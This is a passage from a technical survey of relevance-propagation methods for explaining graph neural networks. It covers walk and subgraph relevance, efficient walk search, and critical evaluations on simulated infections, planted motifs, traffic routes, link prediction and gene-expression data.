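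For the walk A→B→C in the two-round chain, the calculation starts with C's final value of 6. Of this, 4 came from B and 2 from C itself, so the step B→C carries 4. B's value after the first round was also 4, and half of it came from A, so the walk A→B→C gets a relevance of 2. Summing the relevance of all walks that start at the same node gives the ordinary node scores of 10, 7 and 5.

GNN-GI is GNN-LRP with γ = 0, and the Taylor result applies only to that case. For larger γ, no single expansion gives the walk scores, and the justification is again deep Taylor decomposition, which assumes a nearly constant factor. This justification also restricts the choice of rule. Schnake and colleagues show that if γ is applied to the total that node J sends to each number k, instead of to the separate contributions of J's numbers, the resulting relevance is no longer an activation times a factor, so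 the argument doesn't extend to the next layer.

In code, a mask at each layer lets the gradient through at one chosen node and blocks it elsewhere. Each walk requires its own forward and backward pass. Removing the mask at one layer sums the relevance of the walks through all nodes at that layer, which is useful when the walk's position there doesn't matter.

### Walks in trained networks

Schnake and colleagues tested the method on artificial graphs of 20 nodes. In one class, each new node tended to join nodes that already had many edges, which produced hubs. In the other, edges were more evenly distributed. The nodes had no features, so the graph neural network could use only the connections between them. In an example from the class with hubs, walks that passed through the hub or stayed there contributed most to the prediction, while leaves and chains of low-degree nodes contributed little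 or slightly opposed it. Node scores also highlighted certain nodes, but did not show whether those nodes mattered by themselves or together with their neighbours.

The explanation matches how the classes differ, but it covers only one graph. Such an explanation is also easy to believe because readers already know the rule.

Words in a sentence can also have joint effects. In a GNN that classified the sentiment of a sentence with mixed opinions, the combination "best movies" had positive relevance and "boring pictures" had negative relevance. A simpler model that used only separate words counted "like" as positive, although the word before it was "didn't". The GNN handled the negation correctly, and the walks showed how it had combined the words.

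The method also works on an image classifier if each position in the image is treated as a node. For a picture of a teapot, walks in a middle block of the network VGG-16 converged on the handle, spout and knob, and walks in the next block converged on the centre of the teapot. An ordinary heat map would show which parts mattered but not where the network combined them. Nobody knows the correct walks for such a picture, so the example doesn't test the method's accuracy.

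### Which networks it covers

GNN-LRP needs a propagation rule for every kind of layer between the output and the input. Schnake and colleagues give rules or adaptations for several designs:

| Network | What changes |
|---|---|
| Graph convolution | The rule above applies directly. |
| Graph isomorphism network (GIN), whose combine step has several layers | LRP first passes through those layers, then divides each number's relevance among the neighbours that sent it. |
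| Spectral networks, which use several edge matrices at once | The rule adds up the contributions through all the matrices before dividing. |
| SchNet, for molecules | Only LRP-0 applies. |
| Image classifiers | Positions in the image serve as nodes. |

They also include GraphSAGE, a design that averages over neighbours, and suggest that the method could handle networks that merge nodes between layers.

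The output sometimes needs a special rule too. SchNet can predict a molecule's dipole moment, which measures how unevenly its charge is distributed, by computing a vector and outputting its length. Because length is not a linear function of the vector, Schnake and colleagues explain the vector's component along its predicted direction and treat that direction as fixed. For the molecule being explained, this component equals the length that the network outputs.

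Later work extended the method to equivariant networks, in which atoms hold ordinary numbers and also vectors that rotate with the molecule. Esders, Schnake and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Atomic Interactions in Molecules as Learned by Neural Networks*, applied it to one such network, PaiNN, and to SchNet. Bonneau, Lederer and colleagues (2024), in *Peering inside the black box*, used PaiNN and a related design, SO3Net, for simplified models of fluids and a protein. A new kind of layer needs its own propagation rule, so Bonneau, Lederer and colleagues' description of the approach as model-agnostic is too strong.

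Attention-based graph networks compute an edge's weight from the features of the nodes it joins, usually with a softmax. The Taylor result does not cover softmax attention because a softmax is not piecewise linear. One option would be to treat the computed weights as constants, as Xie and colleagues did with the gates of their recurrent unit, but the explanation would then leave out how the network computed those weights.

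### From walks to groups of nodes

A list of walks can be hard to interpret. Bonneau and colleagues point out that a sequence of steps between particles doesn't correspond to a physical quantity, so they add up all the walks that visit the same set of particles. In the two-round chain, this divides the output of 22 as follows:

| Nodes visited | Relevance |
|---|---|
| One node only | 4 |
| A and B | 9 |
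| B and C | 6 |
| A, B and C | 3 |

The last row is the joint effect of the two edges. With three rounds, a walk can visit up to four different nodes, so the depth of the network limits the size of the groups this method can identify.

Esders and colleagues measure the strength of the interaction between two atoms as the share of all absolute relevance that belongs to walks visiting both. In the chain, the interaction between A and C has a strength of 3/22, although no edge joins them. A stricter version counts only walks that visit no other atom, and would give this interaction a strength of zero. Esders and colleagues prefer the broader version because an interaction in a molecule depends on the surrounding atoms. Both versions discard the sign, so a strong interaction may raise or lower the prediction.

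Schnake and colleagues define a subgraph's relevance as the sum of the relevance of all walks that stay inside it. In the one-round chain, that sum matched the network's output after C was deleted. In a trained network, it may only estimate what the subgraph would produce alone, because deleting a node can switch ReLU neurons on or off. In many graph convolutions, deleting a node also changes the weights of the remaining edges, which depend on how many neighbours each node has.

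### Subgraph relevance in one backward pass

The number of walks grows exponentially with depth. The three-node chain has 7 walks with one round, 17 with two, 41 with three and 19,601 with ten. Graphs with more edges per node have many more.

Schnake and colleagues suggested several ways to save time. One is to compute walks between large groups of nodes first, then expand only the most relevant. Another is to abandon a partial walk once its relevance falls below a threshold. On images, where each position receives information only from nearby positions, they could follow many walks at once and needed about 49 backward passes per block.

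Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing*, found that the relevance of a subgraph doesn't require separate walks at all. Their method runs one ordinary backward pass and, at every layer, discards the relevance that goes to nodes outside the subgraph. For {A, B} in the two-round chain, the steps are:

1. Start with A's 7 and B's 9, and discard C's 6.
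2. Undo the second round. A's 7 splits into 3 for A and 4 for B. B's 9 splits into 3 for A, 4 for B and 2 for C. After discarding C's share, A has 6 and B has 8.
3. Undo the first round. A's 6 splits into 4 for A and 2 for B. B's 8 splits into 4 for A, 2 for B and 2 for C. After discarding C's share again, A has 8 and B has 4.

The total is 12, the same as the sum over the eight walks inside {A, B}. The method works because multiplication distributes over addition, so the program calculates the later steps that walks share only once.

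Xiong and colleagues derive this from the sum-product algorithm, a standard method for chains of random events. The probability of a sequence of events is the product of the probabilities of its steps, and the relevance of a walk through individual neurons is likewise a product of shares. Unlike probabilities, the shares can be negative, but the summation works the same way. The algorithm is also called "message passing", but it is different from the message passing in a GNN.

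For a subgraph of n nodes and a network of T rounds, computing relevance in a single pass instead of adding up the walks reduces the number of operations from about n^T to about T·n². On graphs of 25 nodes with a five-node subgraph, adding up the walks took 224 milliseconds with three rounds and 142 seconds with seven, while the single pass took 4 and 10 milliseconds.

The same framework can also count walks that are only partly inside the subgraph. Xiong and colleagues multiply a walk's relevance by a number α between 0 and 1 for each step at which it is outside, and ignore walks that never enter. In the one-round chain, {A, B} gets 6 when α = 0 and 8 when α = 1, where only C→C is left out. A larger α gives nodes more credit for their effect on the rest of the graph. The best value depended on the task, so α is another setting the user has to choose.

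### Searching for the most relevant walks

Subgraph relevance requires the user to choose a subgraph. A user who doesn't know which one to choose needs to find the most relevant walks instead. *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (Xiong, Schnake and colleagues, 2023) finds them with the max-product algorithm, which keeps only the largest value at each step rather than summing them all.

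The exact method EMP-neu searches for walks through individual neurons. It works backwards from the output and records the best continuation from every neuron in each layer, so it doesn't have to list all the walks. To find the second-best walk, it groups the remaining walks by where they first depart from the best one, and takes the best walk across all the groups. It repeats this procedure to find the third and later walks.

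Negative shares make the most relevant walks harder to find because two negative shares multiply to a positive number, so a partial walk with a very negative value may belong to the best complete walk. EMP-neu avoids this problem by ranking walks by absolute relevance and then removing the negative ones. On ten molecules, more than half of the top walks were positive when γ was at least 0.2, so the search had to find fewer than twice as many walks as it needed. But on one artificial graph, the 64 walks with the largest absolute relevance were all negative. EMP-neu found the top 100 walks by absolute relevance in 3.4 seconds, while an exhaustive search took over three hours and produced the same ranking.

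A walk through nodes is usually easier to interpret than a walk through neurons, but harder to find. Its relevance is the sum of the relevances of all neuron-level walks through the same nodes, and many weak ones can add up to more than a single strong one. The order of taking the maximum and the sum matters, so the exact method for neuron-level walks does not work for node-level walks.

Xiong and colleagues therefore propose an approximation, AMP-ave, which assumes that all the neurons in a node pass relevance to a given neighbour in nearly the same way. This means that the columns of the matrix of shares between the two nodes are similar. If the columns were identical, the best later steps would not depend on which neurons the walk used earlier, and the program could choose those steps separately.

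The assumption held fairly well on the four datasets where Xiong and colleagues checked it. The cosine similarity between the columns and their average was more than 0.8 on average, where 1 means they point in the same direction. They also compared AMP-ave with an exhaustive search on ten graphs from each dataset. AMP-ave generally found the correct top walks when γ was at least 0.2, but its accuracy was low for LRP-0, probably because LRP-0 doesn't reduce negative contributions, so the columns can differ in sign as well as size.

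Xiong and colleagues consider this a minor limitation because LRP-0 usually gives poor explanations and is rarely chosen. But LRP-0 is the only rule that Schnake and colleagues could use for SchNet, so AMP-ave may be unreliable for that network. No theorem guarantees AMP-ave's accuracy under any rule. Grouping similar neurons and applying the assumption within each group might help, but computation time would again grow exponentially with depth.

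These are the computing times that Xiong and colleagues report, in seconds:

| Method | Graphs of 25 nodes, three rounds | Graph of 1,000 nodes, four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| AMP-ave, top walk | 0.003 | 0.14 |
| AMP-ave, top 25 walks | 0.12 | 1.2 |
| AMP-ave, top 1,000 walks | 2.6 | 86 |
| IG, edges only | 0.12 | 0.51 |
| GNNExplainer, edges only | 0.37 | 61 |
| GNN-LRP, exhaustive | 15.9 | over 10¹¹ |

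The last figure, an estimate of more than 3,000 years, probably overstates the difficulty. It appears to count all 10¹⁵ sequences of five nodes, including those whose nodes are not connected by edges. The large graph simulates an infection among 1,000 people and has about four edges per person. If everyone had the same number of contacts, there would be about 1,000 × 5⁴ = 625,000 walks along actual edges and self-connections. A search limited to those walks would be far faster, although its running time would still grow exponentially with depth.

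AMP-ave was not compared with an exhaustive search on the large graph, so its accuracy there is judged indirectly, by whether the walks it finds match the known chains of infection.

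## Simulated infections and planted motifs

In Baldassarre and Azizpour's simulated outbreak, sick people infect their non-virtual contacts unless those contacts are immune. The network predicts who will be sick after the simulation's single step.

### One step of an infection

The training data were 100,000 random graphs of up to 30 people. The test graphs had up to 60 people, with different proportions of sick and immune. One round of message passing was enough, because the infection crosses only one edge. Each person had two features with no effect on the outcome in addition to "sick" and "immune", and each contact had one in addition to "virtual". If the network ignores these extra features, a good explanation should give them no relevance.

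The table shows what each method marked in six cases. The first three come from a single graph, where the network used max pooling and predicted everyone's state correctly.

| Case | LRP | Sensitivity analysis | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A healthy person catches the disease | Positive: a neighbour is sick and that contact is not virtual. Negative: another neighbour is healthy and that contact is virtual | The score would rise if the sick neighbour were sicker and the contact less virtual | The same, but positive gradients only |
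| A healthy person has a virtual contact with a sick neighbour and stays healthy | Negative: the person and another neighbour are healthy, and the contact is virtual. Positive: the sick neighbour | The score would rise if the contact were less virtual, or the person sicker or less immune | Only the person's own "sick" feature |
| An immune person has a sick neighbour and stays healthy | Mostly negative, on the person. Slightly positive on the neighbours | The person's immunity | The sick neighbour |
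| Two sick neighbours, max pooling | One of them | One of them | One of them |
| Two sick neighbours, sum pooling | Both | Both | Both |
| Nobody is sick, sum pooling | Mostly the person's own "not sick" feature | The score would rise if the neighbours were sicker and less immune | The same |

Guided backpropagation did worst on the immune person. Immunity lowers the score, and the method sets negative gradients to zero, so it marked the sick neighbour instead. That neighbour is evidence for infection, but the network had predicted no infection.

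Sensitivity analysis found the immunity, but it often described a different outcome from the one that occurred. In another example, where a person caught the disease from a neighbour, it gave high relevance to the infected person's own earlier state, because the score would have been higher if they had already been sick. This doesn't explain how the person became infected, though it may be true of the network.

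In the last row of the table, both gradient methods marked a neighbour's immunity, although under the rule it has no effect on whether the neighbour passes on the disease. The network may have used immunity anyway, for example if immune people in the training graphs were rarely sick, or the gradient may have been misleading. One example can't distinguish between these explanations.

Baldassarre and Azizpour concluded that all three methods found the relevant people and contacts, but that LRP came closest to how a person would describe cause and effect. They judged this by eye from a handful of nodes, and report neither an agreement score nor the total relevance assigned to the uninformative features. The experiment therefore shows that LRP can explain a simple rule sensibly, but not how often it does.

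### Relevance on healthy neighbours

LRP gave negative relevance to healthy neighbours whether or not the person caught the disease. If the person stayed healthy, this fits the rule, because a sick neighbour who met them in person would have infected them. If the person caught the disease from someone else, the healthy neighbour made no difference to the outcome.

But a network can learn the rule perfectly and still use the healthy neighbour in its score. Suppose that a person has two non-virtual contacts, with states s₁ and s₂ coded as +1 for sick and −1 for healthy, and that the network computes

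score = 1.5 + s₁ + s₂

and predicts an infection when the score is above zero. The score is −0.5 if both contacts are healthy, 1.5 if one is sick and 3.5 if both are, so every prediction is correct. With one sick and one healthy contact, LRP gives +1 to the sick one, −1 to the healthy one and 1.5 to the bias. The −1 is accurate, because the healthy contact does lower the score. It just never changes the predicted class.

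The negative relevance is therefore an error if the explanation is meant to identify who caused the infection, but not if it is meant to show how the network computed its score. A healthy neighbour can affect the score even with max pooling, because each person receives several numbers, and the largest value of one can come from a healthy neighbour while the largest value of another comes from a sick one.

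One could test a trained network by switching the healthy neighbour to sick and checking whether the score changes. This would be easy, since any mixture of sick and healthy people is a valid graph. Baldassarre and Azizpour did not report such a test for the infection task.

An agreement score based on these explanations also depends on whether people are ranked by signed or absolute relevance. The healthy neighbour comes last in a signed ranking, which does not lower the score, but may come near the top in an absolute ranking and be counted as a mistake.

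### Chains of infection

Xiong and colleagues set a harder task in their 2023 paper on walk search. They simulated outbreaks among 1,000 people, 2% of whom were sick at the start. In each of four steps, every sick person infected each contact with a probability of 0.6, and nobody recovered. A correct explanation of an infection has to give the chain of people from an initial carrier to the person infected, rather than only a list of important people.

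Xiong and colleagues simulated 100 outbreaks, trained a four-layer network on 80 and tested it on the other 20. The network predicted who would be infected with an accuracy of 82.51%. Perfect accuracy was impossible because chance plays a part in every infection. To estimate the highest achievable accuracy, they built an oracle that was given the contacts, the initial carriers and the probability of infection. It simulated each outbreak 1,000 times and counted how often each person became sick. Its accuracy was 83.1%, so the network predicted infections almost as well as possible.

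They then used AMP-ave, their approximate search, to find the most relevant walks for each prediction. The five most relevant walks included the true chain with a recall of 94.22%. AMP-ave also came close to the oracle's ranking of chains by how often each occurred in its simulations. This is a better sign than the recall alone, because when several chains could have infected someone, the network's input doesn't show which one did, and even a perfect method would sometimes rank the wrong chain first.

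In the illustrated example, only three chains could have infected the person. These were the three most relevant walks, with the true chain ranked first. The ten highest-scoring nodes and the ten highest-scoring edges under integrated gradients (IG) picked out the people on these chains less clearly.

The high recall is less impressive because there are few chains to choose from. The graphs have about four edges per person. If four people can infect each person directly, 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 = 340 routes of up to four steps lead to that person. With 2% of people sick at the start, about seven of these routes begin at a carrier, so five guesses among the seven would often include the right one.

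Short chains are also much more likely than long ones. A single contact with a carrier leads to infection within four steps 97% of the time, while a given chain of four infections is completed only 13% of the time. Someone with a list of contacts and carriers could therefore probably do well without a neural network by naming the shortest chains first. Xiong and colleagues did not test this method, so their comparison does not show how much of the 94% comes from the explanation rather than from the small number of plausible chains.

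Even so, AMP-ave had to find those chains among the very large number of walks through the whole graph, using only the network's weights and activations. It was not given the rule that a valid chain starts at a carrier.

### Rivals built from edge scores

No other fast method scored whole walks, so Xiong and colleagues built two baselines from edge-level IG. They chose IG because it had outperformed GNNExplainer and the other methods in an earlier comparison on a similar infection task. Both baselines took the 25 edges with the highest IG scores and joined them into every possible walk. One scored a walk by the sum of its edge scores and the other by their product, and AMP-ave clearly beat both.

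These were reasonable improvisations, but they had several handicaps:

- If a single edge of the true chain is missing from the top 25, neither competitor can recover the chain.
- The sum favours long walks. Two edges with scores of 0.5 add up to 1, but three edges with scores of 0.4 add up to 1.2.
- The product favours short walks when scores are below 1. The same two edges give 0.25, which is less than a single edge with a score of 0.3.
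- IG gives each edge one score for the whole network, so it can't show in which round the information crossed the edge.

The last handicap is a real limit of edge scores and the reason for using walks. The others come from how the edges were combined. The experiment shows that walk scores are better at finding chains than these combinations of edge scores. No competing method used gradients to score walks directly, so the experiment didn't test whether LRP divides relevance better than gradients do.

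### The shortest path to a sick person

A later experiment did use gradients to score walks. In *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients*, He, Rafiey and colleagues (2025) trained a four-layer network on random graphs of 1,000 people, 50 of them infected. The network predicted how many steps each person was from the nearest infected person, with five or more steps treated as one class. It made no mistakes on the test graph.

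This task avoids two problems with the simulated outbreaks. Nothing in it is random, so a perfect method could find every path. He and colleagues also tested only people with a unique shortest path of fewer than five steps, so each person had only one correct path.

They scored walks by gradients, which is equivalent to LRP-0, and searched for only the most relevant walk. They used two search methods: AMP-ave, which averages over each node's neurons during the search, and their own method, which they present as exact and which sums over neurons only at the end. Their method found 99.07% of the true paths, and AMP-ave found 91.12%. Both took about eight seconds per explanation. In one example, AMP-ave's approximation caused it to take a wrong step at the third layer.

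Most of AMP-ave's errors therefore came from the search rather than the relevance scores. This fits Xiong and colleagues' finding that AMP-ave is unreliable under LRP-0. They used the gamma rule in their own outbreak experiment, with γ falling from 3 in the first layer to 0 in the last.

The 99% is harder to reconcile with their view that LRP-0 usually explains graph networks poorly. A more elaborate propagation rule could have gained at most one percentage point on this task. The task may be unusually favourable, since the network was always right and the path was unique. There was also only one test graph. But this is the clearest success for walk relevance on a known rule, and plain gradients were enough to achieve it.

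### Evidence for and against

He and colleagues also tested whether explanations could separate evidence against a prediction from irrelevant information. They made graphs of 2,000 nodes, 10 of them red, 10 blue and the rest grey. A network with one linear layer learned to predict whether a node had more red or more blue neighbours, and was always right.

If the answer is "red", edges to red neighbours should get positive scores, edges to blue neighbours negative scores, and edges to grey neighbours zero. Edge gradients gave exactly this result. In a one-layer linear network, LRP-0, IG and gradient times input all give the same scores, so LRP would also give this result. GNNExplainer gave scores near zero to both blue and grey neighbours, because its mask can only keep an edge or drop it.

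When He and colleagues added a third colour, edges to the other colours no longer received negative scores, because the network could now add up the evidence for each colour separately. If the red score only counts red neighbours, it doesn't depend on the blue ones. An explanation that leaves out the blue neighbours is therefore faithful, although a person might still describe a blue neighbour as evidence against red.

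### Houses and cycles

Planted motifs test whether an explanation finds a small pattern that the experimenter attached to a random graph, rather than whether it traces a process such as an infection. In the dataset BA-2motif, each graph has 20 ordinary nodes and a five-node motif, either a house or a cycle. The network classifies each graph by its motif. All nodes start with the same feature, so the network can use only the connections to tell the motifs apart.

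Xiong and colleagues trained a three-layer graph isomorphism network (GIN) on 800 of these graphs, and it classified all of the other 200 correctly. They then ranked the edges of each graph by relevance and counted how many of the top edges they needed to cover the whole motif. To get edge scores from AMP-ave, they gave each edge the relevance of the strongest walk that contained it.

AMP-ave recovered the whole motif with fewer edges than any of the other methods tested (edge-level IG, GNNExplainer, a simple gradient map and edge-level LRP). Edge-level LRP divides relevance in the same way as AMP-ave but passes it back only to the edges of the input layer, so its weaker result must come from how the relevance was summarised. An edge that mattered mainly in the second or third round gets little credit if only the first round counts. Xiong and colleagues show the results as curves and don't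 give a figure for how far edge-level LRP fell behind.

The motif is distinctive because it contains every loop in the graph. The graphs have 25.48 edges on average. A cycle has five edges and a house has six, and one more edge attaches the motif to the rest of the graph. That leaves about 19 edges for the 20 ordinary nodes, which is just enough to connect them without forming a loop.

The strongest walks did not always stay inside the motif. Xiong and colleagues list the 100 strongest walks through individual neurons for one graph of each class. In the graph with the cycle, the top 54 run between the five nodes of the motif, and the next 18 run along a chain of four ordinary nodes. In the graph with the house, 34 of the top 64 are outside the motif.

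The network may cause this. Since all nodes have the same feature, it can only count neighbours, then neighbours of neighbours, and so on. The two middle nodes of that chain have two neighbours each, like most nodes in a cycle, so the network may respond to both kinds of node in nearly the same way. If so, relevance on the chain correctly describes the network, even though it counts as an error against the planted motif.

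The network also may not need the whole motif. A house is a five-node cycle with one extra edge, so the network only has to detect that edge or the triangle it creates to tell a house from a plain cycle. The usual ground truth nevertheless counts every edge of the motif as equally important.

Researchers have become more wary of this dataset. Groß, Solanki and Wolf (2026) refer in *B-cos GNNs* to its known instabilities and to work showing that many standard benchmarks have trivial solutions. They regenerated the graphs with stricter labels for the motif nodes and added other datasets. One consists of molecules with a benzene ring that carries two halogen atoms. The network has to sort the molecules into nine classes by halogen (chlorine, fluorine or bromine) and by the positions of the two atoms on the ring. It needs the atom types to identify the halogen and the connections between atoms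 to identify the positions.

This would be a more demanding test for LRP than BA-2motif. Groß and colleagues mention LRP but did not test it. Their experiments compared their own network design with GNNExplainer, IG and a network with a built-in explanation mechanism.

### Motifs in a single large graph

The survey *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2020) compares several methods on BA-Shapes and BA-Community. BA-Shapes, which Ying and colleagues introduced, is a random graph with 80 house-shaped motifs attached, and BA-Community joins two such graphs. GNN-LRP recovered the houses best on BA-Shapes, while GNNExplainer did best on BA-Community. GNN-GI, the version of GNN-LRP without the gamma rule, was competitive with both.

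This comparison used ROC AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen motif edge ranks above a randomly chosen other edge. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) argues that this measure is too favourable because nearly all edges are outside the motif. Suppose a graph has 600 edges, six of them in the house motif, and a method ranks 30 wrong edges first and the six correct ones next. Each correct edge ranks above 564 of the 594 wrong edges, so the ROC AUC is 0.95, but a user who looked at the top 30 edges would see none of the house.

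High values on BA-Shapes are therefore weak evidence that an explanation would be useful. The ranking of the methods is more informative, but it changed between two closely related datasets. The survey describes the planted motifs as only reasonable approximations of the true explanation.

### Traffic through a junction

In *FlowX*, Gui, Yuan and colleagues (2022) designed BA-Traffic, a dataset in which the correct explanation is a set of routes. Each graph is a road map with 20 junctions and 19 roads. Three streams of traffic cross the busiest junction, either two of cars and one of bicycles or the reverse, and the network has to predict which kind has more streams. The networks they trained were correct every time.

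The score is one minus the smallest share of items that a user would have to select, in order of importance, to cover all three streams. Methods that assign importance to walks, including GNN-LRP and GNN-GI, did better than methods that assign it to edges.

The measure gives walks a large advantage, though. A three-layer network has more than 480 walks on such a map, counting steps where information stays at a junction. If the correct explanation is three of these walks, a perfect walk method scores above 0.99. If those walks use six of the 19 roads, a perfect edge method scores 0.68. Part of the gap would therefore exist even if neither kind of method made mistakes.

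The stronger argument for walks is that they show which incoming edge belongs with which outgoing edge when several streams cross the same node. A set of marked edges doesn't show this, so it can't identify the streams.

Gui and colleagues also introduced a dataset called BA-Infection, in which each graph contains two kinds of motif and the network predicts which kind is more common. Despite its name, the dataset doesn't simulate an infection. They did not compare the explanations on this dataset with the planted motifs.

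### A failure in link prediction

The least favourable result comes from link prediction, where the network estimates whether two nodes should be joined by an edge. In *Evaluating Link Prediction Explanations for Graph Neural Networks*, Borile, Perotti and Panisson (2023) tested LRP with the epsilon rule, along with IG, GNNExplainer and Deconvolution, which, like LRP, sends signals backwards through the network.

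The first test used a handwritten model. It represents each node by its own features plus the average of its neighbours' features, and predicts a link between two nodes if their representations are similar. In a graph of five nodes, one edge made the two nodes being compared more similar, one made them less similar and one had no effect. The results of integrated gradients (IG) matched these roles, and LRP gave similar results.

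They then trained networks on two kinds of random graph. In the first, nodes belong to blocks, and two nodes should be linked if they are in the same block. In the second, two nodes should be linked if the new edge would complete a triangle, and the ground truth is the other two sides of that triangle.

In their example from the triangle task, IG and Deconvolution gave good explanations, GNNExplainer marked most of the edges that the network could have used, and LRP failed to find the important edges. Across many predictions, they also measured how many important edges each method marked and how many unimportant ones it left out. They concluded that IG did best throughout and that Deconvolution was a good alternative. They did not recommend LRP.

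The network probably isn't what caused LRP to fail in the triangle example. All four methods explained the same trained model, and IG found the expected edges. If the model had not used the triangle, IG should not have found it either.

The cause is less clear. With a very small ε, the epsilon rule amounts to gradient times input, and He and colleagues found nearly all the correct paths with gradients. One possible cause is a noisy gradient at the actual input. IG averages gradients over many inputs, which would reduce the noise, and Schnake and colleagues preferred the gamma rule to LRP-0 for a similar reason. Another is the implementation, since programs may differ in how they assign relevance to edges without features.

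Borile and colleagues did not test other propagation rules or look for the cause, but they found that the last step of the network can matter as much as the explanation method. When they compared nodes by cosine similarity instead of an inner product, IG's explanations became much worse, and the other methods behaved similarly. Cosine similarity ignores the length of the vectors, and the explanation scores tended to be close to zero.

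## Planted signals and real cancer data in gene networks

Researchers know the right answer for a planted motif, but not for most real biological data. Higgins, Laponogov and colleagues (2026) tried LRP, integrated gradients (IG), sensitivity analysis and GNNExplainer in both settings in *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs*.

The graphs represent networks of genes. Each node is a gene, and its feature is the gene's expression, or how much RNA a cell makes from it. An edge joins two genes whose proteins interact. Every sample has the same graph and differs only in its node features, so an explanation has to find the genes that mattered rather than a distinctive pattern of connections.

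### Four planted signals

The synthetic graphs were small, and each node had a single feature. Most nodes held only random noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. A few signal nodes determined the label, with high values in one class and low values in the other.

| Signal | Nodes in the graph | What determines the label |
|---|---|---|
| Single node | 8 | The value of one node |
| Hub | 10 | A central node (about ±0.8) and its neighbours (about ±2) |
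| Pathway | 12 | The average of five connected nodes |
| Cascade | 12 | A weighted sum over a chain of five nodes, with weights that rise from 0.5 to 1.5 |

For each signal, Higgins and colleagues generated 300 graphs, trained a network with three rounds of message passing and explained its predictions for 20 test graphs. The networks made no mistakes on the test data. LRP used the epsilon rule.

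The paper's main measure is the fraction of the total absolute relevance across all nodes that belongs to the signal nodes. The last column below gives the fraction a method would reach by scoring every node equally. The paper doesn't state how many neighbours the hub had, so that entry is blank.

| Signal | LRP | IG | Sensitivity analysis | GNNExplainer | Equal scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
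| Single node | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Hub | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.68 | – |
| Pathway | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Cascade | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.42 |

LRP and IG did best on every signal. On the pathway and the cascade, the other two methods barely improved on equal scores.

Higgins and colleagues also counted how often the top-ranked node was a signal node. Sensitivity analysis was best at finding a single signal node, ranking it first in every graph, compared with 90% of graphs for GNNExplainer and 70% for LRP and IG. Yet LRP gave that node 65% of the relevance on average, while sensitivity analysis gave it only 27%. The sign of the relevance may explain part of this conflict. The paper defines the top node as the one with the highest score. If that ranking kept the signs, a signal node with a large negative relevance would count as a miss even when it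 dominated the explanation.

A third measure, the share of graphs with at least one signal node among the top five, is too easy to be useful here. In a pathway graph, five nodes picked at random would include a signal node 97% of the time.

### Large inputs receive large relevance

LRP and IG are closely related here, so their near-identical scores are not independent confirmations. With a small ε, the epsilon rule is equivalent to gradient times input. IG with a zero baseline is also equivalent to gradient times input in a ReLU network without biases, because the gradient is constant between zero and the input. The networks in this experiment had biases, which probably explain the small differences in the table. The two methods differed more in the signs of their relevance scores. On the pathway, signal nodes received 90% of IG's positive relevance but 72% of LRP's.

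Multiplying by the input may also explain most of the advantage over sensitivity analysis. Suppose a network adds up the values of the 12 nodes in a pathway graph and checks the sign of the total. If the five signal nodes each have a value of 1, the noise in the other seven, which averages about 0.24 per node, would almost never change the sign. All the gradients are equal, so sensitivity analysis gives the signal nodes 5/12 of the relevance, or 0.42. Gradient times input gives them 5 / (5 + 7 × 0.24), or 0.75. Both figures are close to the measured ones.

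In this example, scoring each node by the size of its feature, without using the network, could also reach 0.75. Higgins and colleagues did not include that baseline. A harder test would give some irrelevant nodes features as large as the signal nodes', so that only a method that follows the network's weights could tell them apart.

### Comparing the propagation rules

In a separate experiment, Higgins and colleagues explained the same trained networks with four propagation rules. The table gives the share of positive relevance on signal nodes, with the share of absolute relevance in brackets.

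| Rule | Hub | Pathway | Cascade | Single node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon | 0.98 (0.97) | 0.94 (0.89) | 0.93 (0.87) | 0.22 (0.16) |
| Gamma | 0.98 (0.98) | 0.94 (0.91) | 0.93 (0.88) | 0.23 (0.22) |
| Alpha-beta | 0.59 (0.84) | 0.57 (0.68) | 0.67 (0.59) | 0.20 (0.21) |
| Z-plus | 0.59 (0.59) | 0.57 (0.57) | 0.56 (0.56) | 0.17 (0.23) |

The epsilon and gamma rules performed almost equally well on the three larger signals, and both ranked a signal node first in every graph. Alpha-beta and z-plus ranked one first in only 60% to 64% of graphs. No rule worked well for the single-node signal, which ranked first in at most a third of graphs.

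Negative inputs probably caused the poor results for z-plus. Higgins and colleagues implement the rule by setting negative inputs and negative weights to zero separately. In one of the two classes, the signal nodes have negative values, so this version gives them little or no relevance. The relevance goes to whichever noise nodes are positive. The rule should work well in the other class, so with equal numbers of graphs in each class, the average share would be near one half. The measured shares are 0.56 to 0.59. A z-plus rule based on the sign of each product would avoid this problem, because a negative input times a negative weight is a positive contribution.

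Alpha-beta has a related problem with signs. On the hub, it put 84% of its absolute relevance on the right nodes but only 59% of its positive relevance, so it must often have given those nodes negative relevance, which counts them as evidence against the prediction.

The comparison is a good reason not to use this version of z-plus on data with negative values. It provides little evidence about features that are never negative, such as one-hot atom types, for which the two versions of the rule are the same in the input layer.

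The epsilon rule scored differently in the two experiments. Its absolute share on the pathway was 0.72 in the main experiment and 0.89 in the comparison of rules. On the single node, its share was 0.65 in the main experiment and 0.16 in the comparison, and the network's accuracy was also lower in the comparison, at 80% instead of 100%. Neither the methods section nor the supplement explains these differences.

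The number of test graphs seems to differ, since the hit rates in the comparison of rules are all multiples of 1/45, not 1/20. Forty-five graphs would be 15% of the 300, the proportion that the researchers set aside for testing. But a larger test set could hardly explain why a network that got every graph right now gets a fifth of them wrong. More likely, the researchers trained new networks or generated new data. If so, repeating the experiment changed LRP's score on the pathway by 0.17, far more than the gap between LRP and IG on any signal.

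The 80% accuracy also makes the single-node results hard to interpret. The network applies the same weights to every node, so it can recognise a particular node only by its position in the graph, and it evidently did not learn to do this reliably. Low relevance on that node may therefore correctly show that the network made little use of it.

### Tumours and the neighbourhoods of four cancer genes

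For the real data, Higgins and colleagues used 1,109 breast tumours and 113 normal tissue samples from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection. They built the graph from the 100,000 connections with the strongest experimental support in STRING, a database of protein interactions. They trained a network of the same design as before to tell tumours from normal tissue, and it reached a balanced accuracy of 89.7% on validation data.

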